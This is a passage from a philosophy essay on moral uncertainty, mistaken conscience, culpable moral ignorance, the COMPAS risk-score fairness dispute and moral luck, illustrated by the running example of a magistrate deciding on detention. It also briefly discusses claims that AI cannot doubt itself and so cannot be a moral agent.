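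Doug could avoid this by giving the absolute view no chance of being true. MacAskill and colleagues think that would be overconfident, since philosophers including Kant seem to have held such views, and no future argument could then change Doug's mind. The problem gets worse because Doug should also give a tiny chance to the view that letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong, and then neither option has a better total than the other.

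Their main reply is that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem. There may be a tiny chance that going to church is the only way into an infinitely good heaven, and nobody has a fully satisfactory account of how to weigh that either. This is a fair defence of treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike, but it doesn't tell Doug what to do. They also suggest that an absolute ban on lying ranks options but gives no amounts, so the voting rule applies and the ban can't overwhelm everything else. This works for Doug's case, but not for that of someone who gives a 1 per cent chance to a view on which lying is a million times worse than letting a person die, because that view does give an amount.

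A good person in Doug's place would lie and save the ten people. She could see that the calculation had gone wrong without being able to say how. People who use the method therefore still need something like Aristotle's practical wisdom to decide which views to include and when to distrust its answer.

### The mistaken conscience

Unlike Doug and Susan, who know that they are unsure, the conscientious magistrate has no doubts. Her schools taught her that the liberty of people from one province matters very little. Aquinas, in *Summa Theologiae* 1-2, q. 19, aa. 5-6, asks whether such a person does wrong if she goes against her conscience, and whether following it excuses her. He thinks she can't be mistaken about the most general principles, which everyone knows by synderesis, but she can misapply them.

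Some earlier writers held that a mistaken conscience binds people only in trivial matters, such as whether to pick up a leaf. If it told them to do something bad in itself, they had no obligation to obey. Aquinas disagrees, because people can only choose a thing as their reason presents it to them. A man who thinks an act is evil and does it anyway has chosen what he takes to be evil, even if the act is really good. Aquinas compares him to someone who scorns a proconsul's order in the mistaken belief that it comes from the emperor, and so scorns the emperor. He even says that a person whose reason presented belief in Christ as bad would do wrong by choosing to believe.

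A mistaken conscience doesn't always excuse the person who obeys it. Aquinas says that the people who killed the Apostles willed something bad, even though they thought they were serving God. In his view, a mistake excuses someone only if she neither chose to be ignorant nor neglected to learn something she was obliged to know. He excuses a man who sleeps with another man's wife because he mistakes her for his own, but not a man who does it because he believes adultery is his duty, since that man ought to know God's law.

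This seems to trap some people, because they do wrong whether they obey their conscience or disobey it. Aquinas answers that they can escape by correcting their mistake. Similarly, a man who does his duty only to be admired does wrong, and he would also do wrong by neglecting it, but he can stop wanting to be admired.

The magistrate can correct her mistake only if something leads her to suspect it, such as a foreign newspaper or a colleague from the province asking why his cousin is in jail. If she has never met anyone who questioned what her schools taught, it is hard to call her negligent. Aquinas allows for this in principle, because he says the way out exists only when a person could have overcome her ignorance. But he also assumes that anyone who doesn't know that adultery is wrong has been negligent, and he would need a further argument to show that nobody can be innocently wrong about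 morality.

A person can have an excuse for an act without having acted well. Aquinas says that a choice is bad if the act is bad or the person believes it is bad, but good only if the act is good and the person believes it is good. The man who mistook another woman for his wife therefore deserves neither blame nor praise.

### Whether moral ignorance excuses

Gideon Rosen, in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), and Michael Zimmerman, in *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), argue that innocent moral mistakes are common.

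1. If someone does wrong because she doesn't know that it is wrong, she is to blame only if she is to blame for not knowing.
2. She is to blame for not knowing only if her ignorance came from something she did or failed to do earlier, such as refusing to listen, and she was to blame for that.
3. Either she knew at that earlier time that she was doing wrong, or she didn't. If she didn't, steps 1 and 2 apply again.
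4. Blame must therefore go back to an occasion when she knew that she was doing wrong.

Rosen's best-known example is a Hittite lord who owned slaves in the ancient Near East and split up families when it suited him. Slavery seemed normal to everyone he knew, so he probably had no doubts about it to ignore. Rosen concludes that he isn't to blame, however terrible slavery was. Rosen also thinks we can seldom be confident that anyone is to blame, because we can seldom be sure that a wrongdoer believed at the time that she was doing wrong. If the ambitious magistrate deceived herself before she signed the order, for example, we would have to find out what she knew when she began to slant the evidence.

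Elizabeth Harman and Nomy Arpaly think that a person can be to blame for her ignorance even if no earlier wrong of hers caused it. In a passage that MacAskill and colleagues quote, Harman writes that believing one's wrong act to be required involves "caring inadequately about the features of one's action that make it morally wrong". The Hittite lord wasn't missing any facts. He could see mothers crying as he sold their children, but it didn't strike him as a reason to stop. Aristotle similarly said that people blame a man for not knowing what he ought to aim at.

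In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Arpaly argues that people can also deserve praise for acts they believe are wrong. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes what he was taught, that slaves are property, so he thinks he is doing wrong and expects to go to hell. Arpaly believes Huck is responding to Jim's humanity, which is what makes helping him right, although Huck couldn't put it that way. If she is right, Huck's case is a serious problem for Aquinas, who has to say that Huck's choice was bad because it went against his conscience.

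MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people are making two different assessments of Huck. He does badly on whether his concerns fit his own moral beliefs, but well on whether he cares about what really matters. They agree with Harman that certainty alone is no excuse, since Hitler may have been certain that he was right. But they think that someone who has honestly done her best to find out what matters, and failed, has done all that anyone can expect of her.

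Both views have uncomfortable implications. If Rosen and Zimmerman are right, a torturer who never felt a qualm may have a better excuse than one who felt a qualm and ignored it. If Harman and Arpaly are right, we can blame people for lacking a concern they never had the chance to develop. Harman's account is also much more convincing for some mistakes than for others. It fits the Hittite lord, who had to disregard suffering right in front of him, but a woman who thinks for years about whether insects matter, and gets it wrong, doesn't seem to care too little about anything.

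Even if the Hittite lord wasn't to blame, he wasn't a good man, because he judged badly every day about the people most in his power. The conscientious magistrate is a less extreme case, because she may treat everyone fairly except people from the one province. She has many of the qualities of a good person and may deserve little blame for what her schools taught her, but she won't be a good magistrate until she stops believing it. A doctor who sometimes makes honest mistakes in diagnosis has no such defect, nor does someone who gets a hard moral question wrong after careful thought and listening to people who disagree.

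### Doubt as part of the capacity

A person has to suspect that she might be wrong before she gives up a mistaken moral belief. Some writers conclude that fallibility or self-doubt is essential to moral thinking.

In a 2023 *New York Times* essay criticizing ChatGPT, republished by ZNetwork, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that "to be right, it must be possible to be wrong". They were discussing explanations, such as the claim that an apple fell because of gravity, and not morality. But later in the essay they say that moral thinking means using ethical principles to limit what we do, and that we should criticize those principles too.

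Their sentence is plausible if it means that being right must differ from merely thinking one is right. If a magistrate's opinion settled whether detaining a man was fair, she would have nothing to find out by reading his file. It doesn't follow that she must be capable of making mistakes. A person who never got a sum wrong would still be right about every sum, and a perfectly wise being, such as believers take God to be, could judge without ever erring. Human beings do err, but that is a limit on their moral capacity rather than a part of it.

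Dörfler and Cuthbert go further in the abstract of *Dubito Ergo Sum* (2024), where they call doubt a necessary aspect of morality and argue that artificial intelligence can't be a moral agent because it can't doubt itself. In the body of the paper they repeat the claim about morality, but they also say, more cautiously, that doubt "may well be indispensable" for moral decisions, and admit that there is no consensus about this. Their example is Hamlet, who agonizes over whether to avenge his father. In their view, a person in doubt has to take in her situation, understand it, and question her own motives.

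People often act well without questioning themselves. A man who sees a toddler fall into a pond should jump in, and he would be no better if he first questioned his motives. Huck doesn't doubt what he has learned about slavery either. He can't bring himself to betray Jim, and decides that he must be wicked. But Huck was lucky that his affection for Jim led him to do the right thing. A person who could never doubt her principles would keep whichever ones she grew up with, so she would judge reliably only if her teachers had been right about everything. So human beings seem to need to be able to doubt themselves in order to be good, even if they needn't do it every time they act.

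MacAskill and colleagues give three reasons for using it fairly often. Moral questions are difficult, and a single mistake in a long argument can change the conclusion. Equally thoughtful and well-read people disagree about many of them. People are also overconfident about almost everything psychologists have been able to check. When they say they are 98 per cent certain of something, they are wrong about 30 per cent of the time. Psychologists can't check moral beliefs this way, because there is no agreed list of right answers. But someone who says he is 99 per cent sure of a moral theory and abandons it within a year was probably too sure.

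MacAskill and colleagues think it reasonable to be confident about some moral claims. One example is that it is normally wrong to kill an innocent adult, and nearly everyone agrees with that. But agreement is not always a good guide. The Hittite lord's friends all agreed with him about slavery, which would have reassured him, although the slaves might have disagreed.

People can also use doubt as an excuse. The ambitious magistrate may tell herself that justice is a difficult subject, that wiser people have disagreed about it, and that she can't be certain the order is unfair. All of this is true, but she didn't have these doubts last week, when she released a man whose case didn't affect her promotion.

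## How good decisions can have unfair outcomes

The ambitious magistrate's doubts are only an excuse, but a careful colleague with honest doubts can still send a harmless man to jail. He loses months of his life, may lose his job, and can reasonably call this unfair. Whether the outcome counts against the colleague depends on how she reached her decision, and people find that hard to judge fairly once they know the outcome.

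### A fair trial that convicts the wrong man

In section 14 of the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) compares a cake, a trial and a bet. Suppose several people want to divide a cake equally. If the person who cuts it has to take the last slice, he will cut evenly, because otherwise he will get the smallest. People know beforehand what a fair result would be, and this procedure reliably produces it. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice and thinks it is rare.

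A criminal trial also has a correct result, which is to convict the defendant only if he committed the crime. But no rules of evidence can guarantee this, so Rawls calls a trial a case of imperfect procedural justice. When a court follows the law carefully and still convicts an innocent man, Rawls says the injustice "springs from no human fault" but from an unlucky combination of circumstances. Betting, by contrast, has no correct result independent of the procedure. If people bet freely at fair odds and nobody cheats, whoever wins may keep the money. Rawls calls this pure procedural justice.

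A trial can convict an innocent man even if every juror behaves perfectly. He still has a complaint, because he didn't commit the crime, and the state should release him and probably compensate him. People misjudge trials when they treat them like dividing a cake, where an unfair result proves that somebody cheated, or like a bet, where the loser has no complaint if the bet was fair.

The phrase "no human fault" applies only when people did their jobs properly under reasonable rules. If a government saves money by giving poor defendants no lawyers, its courts will convict more innocent people, and the government is at fault. Ronald Dworkin's *Principle, Policy, Procedure* (1985) begins with a prosecutor who pursues a man he knows to be innocent. Saving the community money would not justify this. The question is harder when nobody knows whether the man is guilty, because more accurate trials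 cost more and even the best courts make some mistakes.

The magistrate has to predict what a man will do, which is harder than a jury's task of deciding what he has done. If she jails him, nobody will find out whether he would have reoffended.

### Two hundred defendants

Suppose we could find out which defendants would reoffend if released. The magistrate sees 100 defendants from the docks and 100 from the suburbs. If she released them all, 50 from the docks and 20 from the suburbs would reoffend. In each group, she detains 60 per cent of those who would reoffend, and 75 per cent of those she detains would have reoffended. All these numbers are illustrative.

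| | Docks | Suburbs |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend if released | 50 | 20 |
| Would not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| People she detains | 40 | 16 |
| Detained people who would have reoffended | 30 | 12 |
| Harmless people she detains | 10 | 4 |
| Share of harmless people she detains | 20% | 5% |

A harmless man from the docks is four times as likely to go to jail as a harmless man from the suburbs. This can happen even if the magistrate doesn't dislike people from the docks and doesn't know where anyone lives.

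Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula that explains the gap:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless people whom the magistrate detains. The base rate (p) is the share of the group who would reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of detained people who would have reoffended. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people who would reoffend whom she releases.

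- Docks: 50/50 × 25/75 × 0.6 = 0.20
- Suburbs: 20/80 × 25/75 × 0.6 = 0.05

In both groups, she detains one harmless person for every three reoffenders. She detains more reoffenders from the docks, so she also detains more harmless people from there. The docks have fewer harmless people, so each one is more likely to be detained.

The formula is arithmetic, so it applies however the decisions are made, whether by a magistrate or a computer program. If two groups have different base rates, nobody can make PPV and FNR the same for both and also detain the same share of each group's harmless people, unless they detain no harmless people.

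The magistrate could close the gap by jailing 12 more harmless people from the suburbs, but this would help nobody. She could instead demand stronger evidence against people from the docks. To jail only 5 per cent of the harmless people there while still being right about three-quarters of those she detains, she could detain only about 10 people from the docks in total. She would then release 42 or 43 reoffenders from the docks instead of 20, and many of their victims would probably live there too. Better evidence about everyone would be more attractive. If 90 per cent of the people she detained would have reoffended, she would jail about 7 per cent of harmless people from the docks and 2 per cent from the suburbs. The ratio would still be four to one, but far fewer people would suffer.

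### What each side means by fairness

COMPAS, a commercial score used in the United States, estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races.

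Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova analysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that 51 per cent of the black defendants and 39 per cent of the white ones had reoffended within two years. At those rates, a score that was equally reliable for both races and missed the same share of reoffenders would rate black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk about 1.6 times as often as white defendants who did not.

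ProPublica wanted error rates to be equal, which is what fairness means to a harmless defendant. He wants to know how likely someone like him is to be jailed by mistake, and whether that would be less likely if he were white. Northpointe wanted a rating to indicate the same risk for everybody, which matters more to the person making the decision. A magistrate who released a man with a 60 per cent risk of reoffending and jailed another with a 40 per cent risk would struggle to justify her decision to the man she jailed.

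Chouldechova points out that fairness is an ethical idea, not a statistical one, and that the effect of a score depends on how people use it. A harmless man wrongly rated high-risk would lose little if the rating led only to an offer of job training, but ProPublica's complaint is much more serious if the rating leads to jail. The base rates may also be misleading, because official records include only the people who were caught. If the police patrol the docks more heavily, the same behaviour will produce more recorded crime there.

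Equal error rates don't show that a magistrate is fair, either. If she tossed a coin for each defendant, she could expect to jail half the harmless people from each area, 25 of the 50 from the docks and 40 of the 80 from the suburbs. Her error rates would be equal, but deciding that way would be disgraceful. A better test for prejudice is to give her the same file twice with different addresses and see whether her decision changes. But once somebody shows her that she jails harmless people from the docks four times as often, she should at least ask whether a curfew would be enough for some of them, and not caring does count against her.

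### Two careless drivers

Luck can also affect how people judge someone who has behaved badly. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, describes two friends, Hal and Peter, who drink at the same bar and then lose control of their cars while driving home on icy roads. Hal hits a tree, while Peter hits and kills a little girl. In Massachusetts at the time, Hal could expect a $250 fine for drunk driving, while Peter faced two and a half to fifteen years in prison.

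Hal and Peter seem equally reckless, and neither decided who would be standing in the road. Most people accept that we shouldn't blame anyone for what he couldn't control, which philosophers call the control principle. But most people would also find it odd to fine Peter $250 for killing a child. The English philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "moral luck" for cases like this in 1976, and Thomas Nagel replied with a paper of the same name. Nagel described four kinds of luck, which philosophers now usually call by these names:

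- Resultant luck is luck in how things turn out, such as whether a child is in the road.
- Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations a person faces. The ambitious magistrate signed an unjust order because a promotion depended on it. A colleague with the same priorities may have a clean record only because nobody ever offered her one.
- Constitutive luck is luck in one's character and abilities, such as a bad temper or a natural sympathy for strangers.
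- Causal luck is luck in the earlier events that led a person to choose as she did.

Nagel's problem is that the control principle seems to excuse everyone. If we ignore results, circumstances, character and causes, we have nothing left to blame Peter for. Nagel wrote that the area of genuine agency seems to shrink to an "extensionless point", and he didn't think the problem could be solved.

### What luck changes

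A common reply is that luck in how things turn out changes what we know about people or what they owe others, but not how good they are.

Suppose that people released by careful magistrates reoffend 10 per cent of the time and people released by careless ones 30 per cent. If you know nothing about a magistrate, you might think she is equally likely to be careful or careless. If the first man she releases reoffends, you should now think it 75 per cent likely that she is careless. If he doesn't, you should think it about 44 per cent likely. You learn something from the outcome because you couldn't see how she made her decision. If you had read the file and found her reasons excellent, you would learn very little about her from his reoffending.

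Luck also affects what people owe. Peter owes the girl's parents an apology and much else, while Hal owes his neighbour a tree. Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would try to comfort the driver by telling him it wasn't his fault, but we would think less of him if he felt no worse about it than a passer-by did. In Zimmerman's view, Peter is to blame for more things than Hal, including a death, but he isn't more blameworthy.

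This seems right about Hal and Peter's characters, but it makes their sentences hard to justify. David Lewis suggested in 1989 that when the law punishes successful crimes more severely than failed attempts, it in effect runs a lottery. Two people who take the same risk with someone's life face the same chance of a heavy sentence, and one of them receives it. On this view, Hal and Peter's punishment would be more like Rawls's bet than his trial. But judges don't explain sentences to drivers like Peter this way, and it would be strange if they did.

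The reply is also harder to accept for luck in circumstances. Nagel points out that a man who became an officer in a concentration camp might have led a quiet life if the Nazis had never come to power. He adds that a German who emigrated to Argentina in 1930 and lived there harmlessly might have become a camp officer if he had stayed. If luck makes no difference to how good people are, some harmless emigrants were as bad as camp officers. This is easier to accept if we separate character from conduct. An emigrant who would have become a camp officer isn't a good man, because he wouldn't have acted well when it mattered, but nobody can blame him for murders he didn't commit.

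In *Putting the Luck Back Into Moral Luck*, Levy (2019) says that every account of a philosophical problem like this one conflicts with some intuitions, because people's intuitions are never entirely consistent. Psychologists have tried to find out which intuitions people have.

### Experiments on outcome and blame

Cushman tested 1,120 people online in three experiments. Each person read eight short stories. In one, Jenny is welding metal that her partner is holding. The versions differed in whether she wanted to burn her partner's hand, whether she thought she would, and whether it was burned. Cushman then calculated how much of the variation in people's answers was due to each of these three factors.

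| Judgment | What she believed | What she wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The outcome hardly affected judgments of wrongness but clearly affected blame and punishment. In the third experiment, Jenny's partner let go of the metal in time but then burned himself on a different piece. When Jenny had meant to burn him, people blamed and punished her less than when he wasn't hurt at all. This makes little sense, since her intentions were the same and he was worse off. Cushman thinks people use two separate processes, one to work out who caused a harm and another to judge what a person intended. If they find that somebody or something else caused the harm, the first process leads them to clear Jenny.

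In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery (2019) suspected that people would care less about outcomes if they could compare two cases. In their story, two mothers, Anna and Beth, each leave a two-year-old son beside a full bath for five minutes while they answer the phone. Anna's son drowns, but Beth's is unharmed. When 196 people each read about only one of the mothers, they judged Anna more harshly, by about 0.4 standard deviations for wrongness and blame and 0.8 for punishment. Of another 95 people who read about both, 89 per cent thought the two mothers had acted equally wrongly and 87 per cent blamed them equally, but only 64 per cent gave them the same punishment. A repeat with 320 people and a story about lead paint on toys produced similar results.

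Kneer and Machery conclude that the puzzle of moral luck doesn't arise for most people, because they judge the lucky and unlucky alike when they see them side by side. This is good evidence about what people think on reflection. But the participants always read about the dead child first, and seeing both stories made it easy to tell what the researchers had changed. Many participants still wanted to punish Anna more, so part of the puzzle remains. Also, what most people think can't settle whether luck ought to matter.

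In ordinary life, people usually hear only one version of events. Kneer and Machery asked 566 people how likely an accident had been. Those who had read about Anna put it at 59 per cent on average, and those who had read about Beth at 47 per cent, although both mothers had taken the same risk. People who thought an accident more likely also tended to think that the mother should have foreseen it. In *Mental states*, Kupfer et al. (2026) use the term "backwards inference" for reasoning from an outcome to what was in someone's mind.

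Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, looked for ways to keep outcomes from biasing blame in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people. In one story, a strawberry farmer houses her workers near a river and spends the money for flood protection on new kitchens. The river then either stays low or floods and kills three people. Readers who learned about the flood thought it had been more likely, and blamed her more, than readers who learned that the river stayed low. It helped somewhat if they estimated the risk before they heard the ending, or imagined a different ending. It helped most if an expert told them how likely a flood had been. Judges may need the same help. A 2016 study, summarized in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, found the same bias in their decisions about negligence.

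Some psychologists think these readers may be reasoning sensibly. Cushman's participants didn't know whether Jenny had taken any precautions, so when her partner got burned, they may have assumed she hadn't. In *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) tested this idea in two experiments, with 300 and 241 people, using stories about a man who confronts a suspected burglar in his house. Blame depended mainly on how negligent people thought he had been, and the outcome mattered mostly because it changed that judgment. But in the second experiment, which compared a man who harmed the suspected intruder with one who didn't, people generally gave severe punishments only if he had been negligent and had also hurt someone. Nobes and Martin had found much the same pattern for a driver in *They should have known better* (2022).

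These results fit the view that luck changes what people know or think is owed more than it changes how they judge character. Treating a bad outcome as evidence of carelessness is reasonable when there is nothing else to go on, but a mistake when the story has already described exactly what the person did, as it did for Anna and Beth. An official who investigates a magistrate after a released man has killed someone should therefore read the file as it was on the day the magistrate released him, and ideally compare it with the files of similar men who were released and caused no trouble.

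### JoJo

Luck in upbringing is harder to set aside, because it can change how good a person is. The philosopher Susan Wolf gave the best-known example in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987). Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small country, gives his favourite son JoJo a special education and often lets the boy watch him at work. JoJo admires his father and comes to share his values. When he grows up, he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him to do this, and if he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, he says yes.

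On some theories, JoJo is fully responsible because he acts on desires that he endorses when he thinks about them. Wolf believes responsibility also requires sanity, which she defines as the ability to know what one is doing and whether it is right or wrong. She doubts JoJo is responsible, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that what he does is wrong.

Nobody chooses their upbringing, but Wolf doesn't think this excuses everyone. She thinks people can be responsible without having created themselves, as long as they can recognize their faults and correct them. A woman whose parents taught her to be rude to waiters can notice the look on a waiter's face and change how she behaves. If Wolf is right, JoJo can't correct himself in this way about torture.

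Other philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, think that people can deserve blame for attitudes they couldn't help having. JoJo knows that his victims are in agony and thinks it doesn't matter, so it would be strange to tell them that they have no reason to resent him. Most people's views seem to fall between Wolf's and Scanlon's. In 2010 David Faraci and David Shoemaker reported that people who read a version of the story blamed JoJo less than a man without his upbringing, but still blamed him a good deal.

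People may disagree about JoJo partly because the story leaves out facts that would settle the matter. Suppose his father promises him a horse but gives it to his brother, and JoJo complains that this isn't fair. He understands at least some of what is wrong with mistreating people, so he has less excuse for not asking whether his prisoners could make the same complaint. Suppose also that a tutor once told JoJo that torture was wrong, and JoJo had the tutor arrested. JoJo could be blamed for refusing to listen, even if he couldn't be blamed for what he believed at six. If he has no sense of fairness and has never met anyone who disagreed with his father, it is fair to call him cruel, but not to say that he should have known better.

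A fair magistrate may have been lucky where JoJo was unlucky, with parents who listened to both sides of every quarrel. She is still a good magistrate, just as JoJo is still a bad man. His people don't need to know what chances he had to learn better before they overthrow him, but if they put him on trial, the court should find out before deciding how severely to punish him.
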